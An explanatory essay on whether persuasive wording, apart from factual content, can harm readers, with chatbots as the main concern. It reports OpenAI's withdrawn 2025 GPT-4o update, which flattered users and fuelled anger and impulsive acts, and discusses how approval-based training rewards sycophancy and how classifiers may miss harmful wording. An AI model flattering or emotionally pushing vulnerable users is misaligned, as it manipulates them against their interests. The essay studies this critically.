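# Persuasive eloquence as a source of harm distinct from dangerous information

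## The claim, and how wording differs from information

Persuasive eloquence is skill in choosing words that change what people believe, feel or do. The most familiar dangers of speech come from its content, such as a lie about a medicine, a leaked secret or a recipe for a weapon. But a text also affects its reader through its wording, meaning its tone, imagery, emphasis and framing rather than the facts it conveys. Philosophers and teachers of rhetoric have argued about this power since antiquity. The question now also arises with chatbots, which people consult about their private troubles and which produce fluent, often moving prose on demand.

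Suppose a man tells a chatbot at two in the morning that he quarrelled with his sister in March, that she has not called since, and that he is thinking of cutting her off for good. The chatbot could reply, "Your sister has not called since March. You are free to end contact. Some people who end contact with a relative feel relieved." Or it could reply, "Not one call since March. You owe nobody another season of waiting by the phone. There are people who closed that door and felt the whole house go quiet." The two replies contain nearly the same facts, and neither contains a falsehood or anything a criminal could use. But a tired, angry reader might ignore the flat version and act on the moving one. If cutting her off is a mistake he will regret for years, can the moving reply be more dangerous purely because of its wording?

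Those who answer yes, and who think AI companies overlook the danger, rely on an argument in five steps:

1. Wording can change what people believe, feel or do while the facts conveyed stay the same.
2. Some of those changes do serious harm.
3. AI systems produce such wording for people it can hurt.
4. Safeguards look mainly for dangerous information and forbidden topics.
5. So safeguards neglect a real source of harm.

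Any of the premises could be false even if the others are true. Style might move people very little once the facts are the same, or AI might persuade mostly by supplying claims, in which case a safety team would do better to check the claims. The changes in people's attitudes might be real but trivial, such as liking a brand of soap more. Chatbots might use their most moving language only when users ask for it, as when they request a poem. Companies might already look for harmful wording under some other name. The argument also has a small logical gap, since a safeguard that looks *mainly* for dangerous information could still catch much else. The sections below test each step against the evidence.

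### How chatbots learn from approval

A chatbot begins as a language model, a program trained on a large amount of text to predict what comes next. Its developers then train it further on judgments of its answers. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this process for ChatGPT. Engineers first tune the model on examples of ideal responses. They then use reinforcement learning, in which they have the model write several responses to a prompt, score each one, and adjust the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The score combines several signals, including whether the answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it.

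Human comparisons are a common source of such scores. In the set-up that *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback), people look at two replies to the same prompt and choose the one they prefer. Engineers then fit a reward function *r*, which assigns a number to every reply, so that it reproduces the choices:

P(*y* preferred to *y′*) = F(*r*(*x*, *y*) − *r*(*x*, *y′*))

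Here *x* is the prompt, *y* and *y′* are the replies, and F is a curve that rises from 0 to 1 as the gap in reward grows. With the usual logistic curve, a reply that wins three comparisons out of four has a reward about 1.1 points higher than its rival's. The formula doesn't distinguish a reply that won because it was right from one that won because it was a pleasure to read, so phrasing that raters like increases a reply's reward.

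In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to its model GPT-4o that included a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It began withdrawing the update within three days. The model had become more sycophantic, meaning that it agreed with and flattered users more than the facts justified, and OpenAI listed "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions" among its faults. That description also fits the moving reply to the man with the silent sister. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes had together caused the problem and that user feedback had probably amplified it.

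*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) found that human raters had only a weak preference for replies that agreed with them, based on three large collections of human comparisons. An AI grader scored how far each reply sided with the user. In HH-RLHF, where crowdworkers chose the more helpful reply, they preferred the more agreeable one 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9% of the time, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on rival models, and only 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which draws on annotators in five countries. Ties were the most common result in all three, and the preference was often largest where the user had a point and agreement was appropriate.

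When users made invalid claims about morals or personal relationships, however, the gap rose to 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and turned slightly negative in Community Alignment. A quarrel with a sister falls into this category, and what a model learns about it seems to depend heavily on who rates the replies and under what instructions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also measured agreement, not beauty or emotional force. Their figures show that approval can reward a pleasing reply, but offer no direct evidence of how much it rewards a moving one.

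### Classifiers and red teams

Developers add tools such as safety classifiers to catch what a model's training misses. A safety classifier is a model that reads prompts or replies and flags those in forbidden categories. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), staff traditionally collect thousands of examples and label them safe or unsafe under a written policy. The classifier learns to tell the two groups apart without seeing the policy. Newer classifiers, including the gpt-oss-safeguard models, take the policy as an input and reason about whether a text breaks it. Both designs depend heavily on what the people who wrote the policy or chose the examples had in mind.

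Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, worked with the US National Nuclear Security Administration to build a classifier that separates worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. Anthropic compares classifiers to the system that labels spam in email. On several hundred artificial test prompts, the nuclear classifier caught 94.8% of the weapons queries and raised no false alarms, though in real use it wrongly flagged some conversations about news from the Middle East. It guards against dangerous information, which helps a weapons designer just as much when it is clumsily worded as when it is elegantly worded.

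Red-teaming means trying to make a system misbehave in order to find its faults. Government staff red-teamed Claude for a year before work on the nuclear classifier began. Later, some of Anthropic's own red-teamers, who did not know the classifier was running, sent Claude deliberately concerning prompts, and the classifier flagged those prompts.

OpenAI's account of the April update gives some support to the suspicion that such tools miss harmful wording. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with direct harms by malicious users, and none of the company's checks before release tested for sycophancy. A few expert testers had said that the model "felt" slightly off, and some were uneasy about its tone and style, but OpenAI launched it anyway because the measurements looked good. By contrast, Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) names psychological harm and individual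 autonomy among the five dimensions that the company's staff consider when they write policy, alongside physical, economic and societal harm. Anthropic's outside testers include specialists in mental health and radicalisation. A company can state the right concern in its policy and still lack a classifier for it, so the premise about safeguards needs checking against actual policies and tests.

### Aristotle's three means of persuasion

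In the *Rhetoric*, from the fourth century BC, Aristotle held that a speaker persuades through the character he displays, the emotions he arouses in his hearers, and the argument itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's Rhetoric* explains how each works. Speakers win trust by showing practical intelligence, virtue and good will in the speech itself, whatever their real character. Emotion alters judgment, so a juror who feels friendly towards the accused sees a small offence or none, while an angry juror sees a serious one. Argument persuades by proving something or seeming to.

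An emotional appeal may consist entirely of facts, so Aristotle's division of persuasion into argument, character and emotion doesn't match the division between information and wording. He advises a speaker who wants to make an audience angry to get them to think that somebody has slighted them and had no right to. That is a claim about what happened, and the speaker can make it in the plainest language.

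Aristotle makes the distinction between wording and information more explicit in the third book of the Rhetoric, where he turns from what an orator should say to the different ways of saying the same thing. He thought that phrasing made some difference to clarity, "although not a great difference". He recommended metaphor, partly because it helps to set a thing before the hearers' eyes. He also thought ornament should be limited. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that hearers who notice a speaker dressing up an everyday subject begin to suspect his motives. Eloquence may therefore be less persuasive when hearers notice it.

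### Bostrom's information hazards

The current vocabulary for dangerous knowledge comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *Information Hazards* (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Because the definition requires only a risk, the research group Convergence Analysis points out in *What are information hazards?* that a paper on a worrying technology can be a hazard even if the technology later proves safe. Sometimes the only person in danger is the one who learns the fact.

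Bostrom distinguished six modes in which information passes from one person to another, each with its own hazard. A *data hazard* comes from specific data that create risk if released, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or a blueprint for a thermonuclear weapon. An *idea hazard* comes from a general idea, even without detailed data. The idea that fission could drive a bomb, for example, may be enough for a capable physicist. An *attention hazard* comes from pointing out a potent fact that is already public, which saves an adversary the search. A *template hazard* comes from offering a model to imitate, such as a bad role model. A *signalling hazard* comes from what words or actions reveal about a person, as when serious scholars avoid a subject because cranks like it.

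The remaining mode is the one relevant to eloquence. An *evocation hazard* is the risk that "the particular mode of presentation used to convey some content" will "activate undesirable mental states and processes". In Bostrom's example, a vivid description of an event can set off psychological processes that stay dormant when someone recounts the same event in dry prose. He thought the last four modes, from attention to evocation, were especially easy to overlook. The introduction by Convergence Analysis tends to support him, since it explains data, idea and attention hazards and adds spoilers for films and novels, but omits evocation.

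Other examples in the paper help to distinguish harm caused by wording from harm caused by information. Bostrom observes that a vivid account of a great Bordeaux can harm a recovering alcoholic. It is doubtful that a line on a price list would do the same. He also describes a dying mother whose only son has been fighting in a distant war. If a letter with news of his death reaches her in time, she will spend her last days in despair, and no choice of words could spare her much of it. Bostrom calls this a psychological reaction hazard. Strong feeling in a reader is therefore poor evidence that the wording caused it, since some facts are unbearable however they are phrased. In other cases the cause is harder to identify. Bostrom classes the wave of suicides that followed Goethe's novel *The Sorrows of Young Werther* (1774) as an influence of bad role models, but the episode alone does not show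 how much was due to the hero's example and how much to Goethe's prose.

The obvious precaution against a data hazard is to keep the data from spreading. For distraction and some hazards that work through bias, Bostrom suggests choosing a suitable format and context for the information instead. The man with the silent sister could hear every fact in the moving reply without harm if someone worded them differently.

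However, Bostrom's scheme does not quite fit the claim about eloquence. It covers only true information, so it excludes eloquent lies. In a footnote, he also excludes harm that utterances do as acts, such as the enormous damage done when a dictator proclaims "Invade that country!" His list therefore omits orders, vows and incitements, although eloquence has often done its worst harm through them.

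A subtler mismatch is that Bostrom counts evocation as a way of transferring information, the kind "contained in the particular way some content is formulated and expressed", so his category is not quite "harm without information". His view has some merit, because a choice of words often does tell the reader something. A surgeon who speaks of survivors and never of deaths may be revealing what he would do in the patient's place. But it is hard to believe that the alcoholic's craving comes from anything he has learned about the wine or its admirer. The argument about eloquence needs a line between facts and wording that Bostrom had no reason to draw.

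### Holding the facts fixed

A fixed-facts comparison draws that line by experiment. A researcher takes two texts that convey the same facts in different words, gives each to a similar group of readers, and measures what the readers then believe, feel or do. If *Y*(*f*, *w*) is the average outcome for facts *f* in wording *w*, the effect of wording is

*Y*(*f*, moving) − *Y*(*f*, flat)

and the effect of an extra fact is the change in *Y* when *f* grows and *w* stays as it was. Averages need care where harm is the concern. If a moving text shifts one reader in a hundred by 50 points on a 100-point scale and leaves the rest alone, the average shift is half a point. A persuasion researcher would call that negligible, and the one reader might be the alcoholic.

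The harder part is writing two texts that state the same facts. The replies about the sister come close but don't quite do this. "You are free to end contact" means the person may stop, while "You owe nobody another season of waiting" means they have no duty to continue. A critic could fairly say that the moving reply did better because its claim was stronger.

Accounts of a massacre show, on a larger scale, how hard it is to separate wording from information. Take the invented sentence "Soldiers shot dead 31 villagers, nine of them children, on the morning of 4 May." A writer could recast it as "On the morning of 4 May the soldiers opened fire. They killed thirty-one villagers. Nine were children." The facts are the same and only the rhythm and order have changed, so any difference in effect comes from the wording. But the new version is only modestly vivid. A reporter who wanted readers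 to weep would mention the breakfast still on the table and the name of the youngest child, which are additional facts. Comparing an eyewitness's essay with a news agency's paragraph therefore measures detail and style together.

A poem that praises dying but reports no event and names no method contains almost no factual information to hold fixed when testing the effect of its wording. A classifier trained to find methods would find nothing in it. The poem does express an evaluation, that death is welcome, and readers can accept an evaluation much as they would a fact. The fair comparison is therefore with a plain paraphrase that contains the same praise. If the poem moves readers and the paraphrase does not, the difference is due to the wording. Comparing the poem with a blank page would attribute to the wording any effect the idea could have had on its own.

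A slogan can imply factual claims without stating them. "Take back our river" is grammatically a command, but it presupposes that the river was once ours and that somebody took it. A flat version has to state both claims: "The river used to belong to us, others took it, and we should recover it." Readers who disputed the history might reject the flat version and still chant the slogan. Part of a slogan's power may therefore be that people accept a claim they would have questioned if it had been stated.

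The clearest case is a true statistic that a writer can state as either a gain or a loss. A reader who can subtract gets the same information from "Of 100 patients who have this operation, 90 are alive five years later" as from "Of 100 patients who have this operation, 10 are dead five years later." Psychologists have run many framing experiments with pairs like this one, and these experiments are the most direct test of whether wording alone can change a decision.

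### Neighbouring harms

The same method helps separate harmful wording from other kinds of harmful speech. A reader rewrites the text as flatly as possible without changing its content, then checks whether it is still harmful.

The harm from a falsehood usually comes from what it claims rather than how it is worded. A leaflet that wrongly calls a carcinogenic drug safe will hurt its readers even if the prose is dull. Eloquence can add to that harm by making a lie easier to believe. But emphasis can also mislead even if every sentence is true, as when an advertisement describes a drug's benefits at length and mentions its risks once, in a subordinate clause.

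Hate speech attacks people for belonging to a group, and it too can remain hateful when reworded plainly. A memo that calls for the expulsion of a minority is hateful even in dry official language. But a speaker who compares the same minority to vermin also evokes disgust, through a metaphor that contains no fact anyone could check. A paraphrase without the metaphor would be less harmful.

A threat harms the hearer by making him expect injury. "It would be a shame if your shop burned down" is polite, but a shopkeeper understands it as well as he would a shouted threat. Wording can increase his fear, but most of the harm comes from his understanding what the speaker intends. Threats are also among the acts that Bostrom set aside, since the speaker is doing something to the hearer as well as telling him something.

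The harm from instructions for making a poison or breaking into a network depends least on eloquence, because style doesn't make them more useful. But a text can both instruct and encourage, for example by explaining a dangerous act and making it sound brave. A filter that looks for methods could remove the explanation and leave the encouragement, which would still reach a reader who already knew the method.

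## How wording changes minds when no fact is added

In psychology's best-known comparison of different wordings of the same facts, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people in 1981 to suppose that a disease was about to kill 600 Americans and that the government had to choose between two programmes. Half the participants read that programme A would save 200 people, while programme B had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. The other half read that 400 people would die under programme C, while programme D had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. Programmes A and C are identical, as are B and D. Yet about 75% of the people who read about lives saved chose the certain outcome, A, and about 75% of those who read about deaths chose the gamble, D, as Kühberger recounts in *A systematic review of risky-choice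 framing effects* (2023).

Tversky and Kahneman explain the effect with prospect theory, which holds that people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from some reference point, and that each extra life saved or lost counts for slightly less than the one before. In their 1992 version, a gain of *x* has the value *x*^0.88 and a loss of *x* has the value −2.25*x*^0.88. Ignoring the theory's adjustment of probabilities, saving 200 people for certain is worth about 106 and a one-third chance of saving 600 is worth about 93, so the sure thing looks better. The certain death of 400 people is worth about −439 and a two-thirds chance of 600 deaths about −418, so the gamble looks better. On this account, the words "saved" and "die" affect the choice only by setting the reference point.

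The effect has replicated unusually well. In the Many Labs project, laboratories repeated well-known experiments and pooled every result, whether or not it was significant. Responses to the two wordings of the disease problem differed by 0.60 standard deviations (*d* = 0.60). Kühberger translates this into a rise from 36% to 64% in the share of people making a given choice. A survey of more than 100,000 people in 49 countries gave almost the same figure. When DeKay and colleagues varied the subject, the numbers, the probabilities and the order of the options, the gap still averaged about 26 percentage points. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *priming effects are fake but framing effects are real*, contrasts this record with the failed replications of social psychologists' research on priming, the idea that brief exposure to a word or image sways later judgments.

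But the disease is invented, and the choice affects no one. Wording does much less in ordinary advice, where a campaigner stresses either the benefits of doing something or what people lose by not doing it. Kühberger reports that earlier meta-analyses found an effect on persuasiveness of about *d* = 0.10. Across 24 randomised trials of messages about cancer, loss wording somewhat increased detection behaviours in the short run, but framing did not change attitudes or intentions. In studies of food, positive wording considerably improved people's attitudes (*d* = 0.82) but had almost no effect on their intentions (*d* = 0.05). Wording can reliably shift a forced choice between two hypothetical options, but that is a much smaller change than making a man cut off his sister.

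### Metaphor

A metaphor helps readers think about something unfamiliar or abstract in terms of something they know well. Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011), in *Metaphors We Think With*, tested this with a short report about rising crime in a fictitious city. Some readers got a version that called crime a beast ravaging the city, and others got one that called it a virus. Readers of the beast version were more likely to propose enforcement, such as building more jails. The single metaphor produced larger differences than those that already existed between Democrats and Republicans. Yet when asked what had influenced them, readers seldom mentioned the metaphor and cited the report's statistics instead.

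The word "beast" had an effect only when the report applied it to crime. To test whether the word alone put people in a punitive mood, the researchers had other participants supply a synonym for "beast" or "virus" and then read the report without the metaphor. The two groups' proposals did not differ, according to Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024) in *The Psychology of Framing*.

The metaphor result is less reliable than the disease problem result. In *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers ran four follow-up experiments that added a version with no metaphor, and found no difference between the effects of the beast and virus metaphors. Reading about crime made people favor enforcement more, whatever the metaphor. The two sets of results are compatible if the effect depends on details of the text and the questions, but then nobody can assume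 that a given metaphor will work.

In an experiment by Hauser and Schwarz, which Flusberg and colleagues describe, participants read about Joe, who had just learned that he had cancer. Two versions of the text were almost identical, except that one called his illness a battle and the other called it a journey. Readers of the battle version agreed more with fatalistic statements, such as that people who are meant to get cancer will get it whatever they do. Hauser and Schwarz suggest that this was because the idea of a battle includes the possibility of surrender. If they are right, a cliché usually meant as encouragement made readers more discouraged, and a writer could use it without intending any harm.

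Changing a single verb may be enough to alter people's judgments. In 1974 Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer showed people films of car accidents and asked how fast the cars were going when they "smashed" or "contacted" each other. The estimates averaged 40.8 miles per hour for "smashed" and 31.8 for "contacted". Other researchers have not consistently reproduced the result. It is also debatable whether the two questions contain the same facts, since "smashed" suggests that the cars were going fast.

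### Rhyme and ease of reading

Rhyme can change the wording of a claim while changing little else. In *Birds of a feather flock conjointly (?)* (2000), McGlone and Tofighbakhsh asked participants to judge how accurately aphorisms described human behaviour. One was "What sobriety conceals, alcohol reveals", and its altered version replaced "reveals" with "unmasks". Participants judged the rhyming originals more accurate than the altered versions. The theory is that people take the ease of reading a sentence, which psychologists call processing fluency, as a sign that the sentence is true.

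In earlier work, McGlone and Tofighbakhsh (1999) discussed the saying that opposites attract. American students judged it more accurate than an unfamiliar sentence making the same claim, even though they also accepted the contradictory saying about birds of a feather. But a student might reasonably think that a saying must contain some truth to have lasted so long. The American Scholar's *If It Talks Like the Truth* explains that the researchers addressed this in a later experiment by collecting 30 rhyming aphorisms that neither they nor the participants knew, and replacing the last word of each with a synonym that did not rhyme. A reader could still have guessed that a rhyme was an old proverb, but that is a weak reason to believe it.

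The rhyming aphorisms lost some of their advantage when the experimenters cautioned participants to separate an aphorism's poetic qualities from its meaning. Aristotle had similarly expected listeners to become suspicious when they notice ornament. Later researchers also found no significant difference in credibility between rhyming and non-rhyming slogans in social advertising. So sound alone can make a sentence seem truer, at least when readers have little else to judge by and aren't thinking about the sound. But the participants were judging whether a stranger's remark about drink was accurate, and believing a proverb too readily rarely harms people.

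Flusberg and colleagues describe other ways that fluency, the ease of taking in words, affects judgment. People tend to trust someone more when that person's name is easy to pronounce, and they judge authors who write needlessly complicated prose to be less intelligent. A message about recycling was more effective when its moral appeal matched the reader's politics, apparently in part because readers found the matching message clearer. But Flusberg and colleagues also consider fluency understudied as an explanation of framing, and the relation between easy reading and belief is not simple.

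### Stories and fear

Vivid stories and frightening messages seem like typical cases of Bostrom's evocation hazard. They are also the cases in which researchers find it hardest to keep the facts constant.

Melanie Green and Timothy Brock proposed in 2000 that a story persuades by transporting its readers, absorbing their attention, imagery and feelings until they stop arguing with it. In their best-known experiment, people read about a psychiatric patient who kills a small girl in a shopping centre. Readers who were more absorbed held beliefs more consistent with the story, and it made little difference whether the experimenters had presented it as fact or fiction. Kurt Braddock and James Dillard pooled experiments on narratives in 2016 and found modest effects on beliefs, attitudes, intentions and behaviour, with correlations between 0.17 and 0.23.

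However, Braddock and Dillard's figures come from comparing people who received a story with people who did not, so they combine the effect of the events with the effect of the telling. Comparisons between stories and statistics come closer to isolating the effect of wording. Saar Zebregs and colleagues found in a 2015 meta-analysis that statistical evidence had more influence on beliefs and attitudes, and narrative evidence more on intentions. The effect on intentions would worry anyone concerned about rash acts, although the comparison is still imperfect because an anecdote and a statistic contain different facts.

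A fear appeal describes a danger and recommends a way to avoid it. In an influential theory from the 1990s, Kim Witte proposed that frightened people follow the recommendation if they believe it works and they can carry it out. Otherwise they deal with the fear instead of the danger, for instance by denying the danger. In 2015 Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined 248 samples, with more than 27,000 people, and found an average effect of *d* = 0.29 on attitudes, intentions and behaviour. Messages had larger effects when they also told people they could protect themselves. The researchers found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired, so Witte's second prediction has weaker support than her first.

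A frightening leaflet about smoking usually says more about tumours than a calm one does, so these averages also combine facts and wording. Comparing gain and loss frames tests emotion more cleanly because the facts stay the same. According to Flusberg and colleagues' summary of a meta-analysis by Robin Nabi and colleagues, gain frames tend to produce positive emotions and loss frames negative ones, and the frames have more influence when they produce these emotions. Emotion is therefore probably part of how wording works, but its effect on persuasion is small when the facts are held constant.

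### When people weigh arguments and when they follow cues

The elaboration likelihood model, which Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed in the 1980s, is the standard account of why the same message persuades one reader and not another. "Elaboration" is their word for thinking about the arguments in a message. People weigh the arguments when they have both a reason and the ability to do so, which Petty and Cacioppo call the central route to persuasion. People who are tired, distracted or indifferent take the peripheral route and rely on cues, such as whether the speaker is an expert or whether there seem to be many arguments. Most cases fall between the two.

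In their classic 1981 test with Rachel Goldman, students heard arguments for requiring an extra exam before graduation. They were told that their university might introduce it either the following year or in ten years. The arguments were either strong or weak, and came from either a commission led by a Princeton professor or a high-school class. Students who might have to take the exam responded mainly to the quality of the arguments, while those who would have left by then responded mainly to the source.

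Later tests have had mixed results. The model implies that people who enjoy thinking are more sensitive to the quality of arguments. A further round of Many Labs did not find this in 2016, but Petty and others then reported the expected pattern with revised materials.

In this model, eloquence can affect readers in several ways. A reader who isn't thinking hard may take it as a cue that the writer is clever or sincere. It may also hold the attention of a reader who would otherwise skim, which makes a good argument more persuasive and a bad one less so. And it may bias a careful reader's thinking, so that he finds more reasons on one side. Petty and Cacioppo also hold that opinions formed through cues fade sooner than those formed through thought. This lessens the worry about lasting opinions, but a man at two in the morning needs only a few minutes to send his sister a message he cannot take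 back.

Wording can move careful people as well as careless ones, so a warning to think carefully may not be enough. Kühberger does cite experiments in which framing had a larger effect under time pressure and a smaller one when people had to deliberate. But he finds no consistent relation between a person's thinking style and susceptibility to frames, and even skill with numbers makes little difference. One explanation is that some people respond to a frame because they have understood it well.

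### Information leakage

This explanation is the main objection to the first premise. Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, argue that logically equivalent descriptions can give a listener different information. They call frames information equivalent only if a listener can infer nothing relevant to the decision from the speaker's choice between them. If speakers tend to choose one frame in some circumstances and another in others, the choice leaks information about the circumstances.

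The encyclopedia entry *Framing Effects* gives the example of a research team whose projects sometimes succeed and sometimes fail. Managers give the team more money when they read its success rate than when they read the equivalent failure rate. Tversky and Kahneman would count this as a breach of description invariance, the principle that a rational person's choices should not depend on how someone describes the options. But people are more likely to mention a team's success rate when the team generally impresses them, so a manager who hears that rate also learns something about the speaker's opinion and is sensible to take that opinion into account.

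The wording of the disease problem may leak information in a similar way. A reader can take "200 people will be saved" to mean that *at least* 200 will be, and "400 people will die" to mean that at least 400 will. The two programmes are then no longer the same, and the one described by its deaths is worse. The psychologist David Mandel found that the framing effect disappeared when he added the word "exactly" to the options, though Flusberg and colleagues note that other researchers have found conflicting results. Kühberger describes a simpler remedy, which is to complete the sure option. The original mentions only the people who live or only the people who die, while the gamble mentions both possibilities. When experimenters changed the sure option to "200 people will be saved and 400 people will die", the effect disappeared. Sher and McKenzie claimed only that leakage explains framings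 of a single attribute, like the success rate, and left the disease problem open.

Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How syntax promotes stereotypes*, tested whether wording has a stronger effect on people who are better at inferring from "Ys are as good as Xs" that the Xs are the standard. In the first experiment, 597 participants read a report of a real study in which boys and girls had done equally well in mathematics. For half of them the report repeated that girls do as well as boys, and for the other half that boys do as well as girls. Participants then had to say which sex was naturally more skilled. They also answered questions about invented groups, which measured how well they made the inference.

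Most participants (71%) said that one of these comparisons had influenced their answer. Of these, 51% chose boys when the report said that girls did as well as boys, and 29% chose boys when it said that boys did as well as girls. Among the other participants, the figures were 77% and 35%. People who were better at detecting the implication were more likely to choose the group that the sentence treated as the standard, and this held in a further experiment with groups that carry no stereotype about mathematics. Those who recognised the comparison's influence seem to have resisted it mainly when it suggested a stereotype they could reject.

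So a reader can be misled because they understand language well. The report gave no evidence that boys were naturally better at mathematics. Anyone who drew that conclusion had made a reasonable guess about what the writer took for granted and then come to believe it themselves. The inference is only as reliable as the speaker's reasons for choosing the words. If a chatbot mentions the success rate because raters liked cheerful answers during its training, its wording reflects the raters' preferences and is not evidence that the team is impressive. Leakage may therefore show that listeners respond rationally to wording without making them any less likely to be misled.

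Information leakage weakens the fixed-facts comparison. Two texts that state the same facts may imply different ones, so an experimenter who compares them measures the effect of the wording together with whatever readers infer from it. To reduce the problem, the experimenter can state both halves of each statistic, as in the completed disease problem, or tell readers that a coin toss decided which version they received, so that the wording reveals nothing about anyone's opinion. If an effect persists under both precautions, information leakage is an unlikely explanation. The effect of rhyme is more likely to persist than most, because the choice between "reveals" and "unmasks" conveys almost nothing about alcohol.

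Whether an implied fact counts as part of what a text conveys is partly a matter of definition. Fisher (2020), in *Meaning and framing*, discusses whether information about the reference point, which scholars usually treat as inferred from context, might be part of the sentence's meaning. The distinction matters less for preventing harm than for the philosophy of language, because the writer has still changed what the reader believes by changing only the words, and someone who checks the stated facts will find nothing wrong with either version.

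### Persuasion by interpretation

A persuader can also leave the facts alone and offer a new account of what they mean. The economists Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2019) analyze this mathematically in *Using Models to Persuade*. Estate agents who say that houses in a district are expensive because of its schools may be telling buyers nothing new about the prices or the schools, only how the two are connected. Schwartzstein and Sunderam call such an interpretation a model and define it as a likelihood function, which gives the probability of the known data in each possible state of the world.

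The listener begins with a prior belief about the world and a default interpretation of the data. On hearing another interpretation *m*, the listener works out its fit, meaning how probable it makes the data overall:

fit of *m* = sum over all states of (prior belief in the state × probability of the data in that state according to *m*)

The listener adopts the new interpretation if it fits at least as well as the default, and then updates the prior belief by Bayes' rule.

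Suppose a woman has had three job applications rejected and wonders whether her prospects are poor. Before the rejections she put the probability at 0.3. She thinks that an application fails with probability 0.8 if her prospects are sound and 0.9 if they are poor, so three rejections in a row have probability 0.8³ = 0.512 or 0.9³ = 0.729. The fit of her own interpretation is

0.7 × 0.512 + 0.3 × 0.729 = 0.577

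and her belief that her prospects are poor rises to 0.3 × 0.729 / 0.577, or 38%.

Now someone tells her that people with poor prospects *always* get rejected, and says nothing new about anyone else. The fit of this interpretation is 0.7 × 0.512 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.658. Because this is more than 0.577, she accepts the interpretation, and her belief that her prospects are poor rises to 0.3 / 0.658, or 46%, even though she has learned nothing further about her applications.

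A more ruthless persuader might say that anyone with sound prospects has only an even chance of rejection each time. If she accepted this as well, her belief would rise to 77%. But the fit would be only 0.388, because she started out thinking that her prospects were probably sound, and on his account three rejections would then be a surprise. So she keeps her own interpretation. The table compares these possibilities with two others.

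| Interpretation | Three rejections if sound | Three rejections if poor | Fit | Belief in poor prospects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her own | 0.512 | 0.729 | 0.577 | 38% |
| Poor prospects make rejection certain | 0.512 | 1 | 0.658 | 46% |
| The gloomiest she would accept | 0.396 | 1 | 0.577 | 52% |
| Sound applicants fail only half the time | 0.125 | 1 | 0.388 | 77%, but she rejects it |
| Everyone is being rejected this year | 1 | 1 | 1 | 30% |

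The limit of 52% follows from a theorem in the paper. By Bayes' rule, her new belief in a state equals her prior belief in it, times the probability of the data in that state, divided by the fit. The probability of the data cannot exceed 1, and the fit cannot fall below that of her default interpretation, or she would refuse the new one. Therefore

new belief in a state ≤ prior belief in that state / fit of the default

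which here is 0.3 / 0.577, or 52%. Schwartzstein and Sunderam also prove the converse, that a persuader can bring about any set of beliefs within these limits if the listener is willing to consider every possible interpretation. They regard such complete openness as unrealistic, so 52% is the most that a persuader could achieve and in practice he would probably achieve less.

The limit rises when the listener finds the data harder to explain. After seven rejections, the woman has a 49% chance of poor prospects on her own interpretation, but the fit of that interpretation has fallen to 0.290. This is below her prior of 0.3, so the limit exceeds 100% and no longer constrains a persuader. A persuader could tell her that seven rejections are inevitable for people with poor prospects and impossible for everyone else, and on this model she would become certain that her prospects are poor. A long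 run of bad luck gives a person more evidence but also leaves her more open to a bad explanation.

A wrong interpretation can be more convincing than the right one. In the paper's main example, an entrepreneur has failed twice and then succeeded three times, with the same true probability of success each time. An investor who knows the probability hasn't changed expects the next company to succeed with probability 57%. A persuader says that the entrepreneur has changed and that only the last three companies count. This record has a probability of 8.3% under the persuader's account and 1.7% under the true one, so the investor accepts the persuader's account and expects success with probability 80%. The persuader has the advantage of choosing an explanation after seeing the results.

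Competition between persuaders provides some protection, though not by making people more accurate. If a friend tells the woman that everyone is being rejected this year, that interpretation fits what happened perfectly, so she adopts it over the gloomy one. Her belief returns to 30%, as if she had never applied. Schwartzstein and Sunderam find that rival persuaders tend to neutralise the data, because people adopt explanations that make the past look inevitable, and these are of little use for predicting the future. They also find that a persuader does better by sending each listener a private message suited to their prior beliefs than by sending everyone the same public message. A conversation with a chatbot is private, and there may be no rival persuader in it.

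All this assumes that listeners cannot think of new interpretations and ignore the persuader's motives. Schwartzstein and Sunderam report that their main results hold qualitatively when listeners are more sceptical. Barron and Fries's *Narrative Persuasion* found in preregistered experiments that explanations shifted people's beliefs about known data, and that explanations that fit the data well were more persuasive. Aina's *Tailored Stories* extends the theory to persuaders who do not know what the listener has seen and so offer interpretations in advance.

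Schwartzstein and Sunderam contrast offering a new interpretation with supplying information, and their *Online Appendix* uses "framing component" for the effect of replacing the true interpretation with the persuader's. But an interpretation such as "People with poor prospects always get rejected" is a statement about the labour market, and it could be false. By the test of the flat paraphrase, it is a claim rather than a matter of wording, because it would have the same effect in their model however dull the sentence. Nothing in the equations represents style. The model shows that people can change their minds without learning any new fact about their own case, but it doesn't show that wording alone can change them.

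Eloquence may still lead readers to accept an interpretation without questioning it. Schwartzstein and Sunderam quote a saying that American politicians use to reassure donors after doing badly in the Iowa caucuses: "They pick corn in Iowa and presidents in New Hampshire." If a politician said plainly that Iowa results do not predict who becomes president, a donor might ask for the figures. The joke makes the same claim without prompting that question. An experimenter could measure the effect of the wording by giving some donors the joke and others the plain sentence, then comparing their responses.

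## Facts against rhetoric in experiments on AI persuasion

The largest experiments on persuasion by chatbots suggest that a chatbot changes minds mainly by making many factual claims, and that well-known rhetorical techniques add little or even make it less persuasive. If so, a safety team worried about persuasion should check a chatbot's claims before its style.

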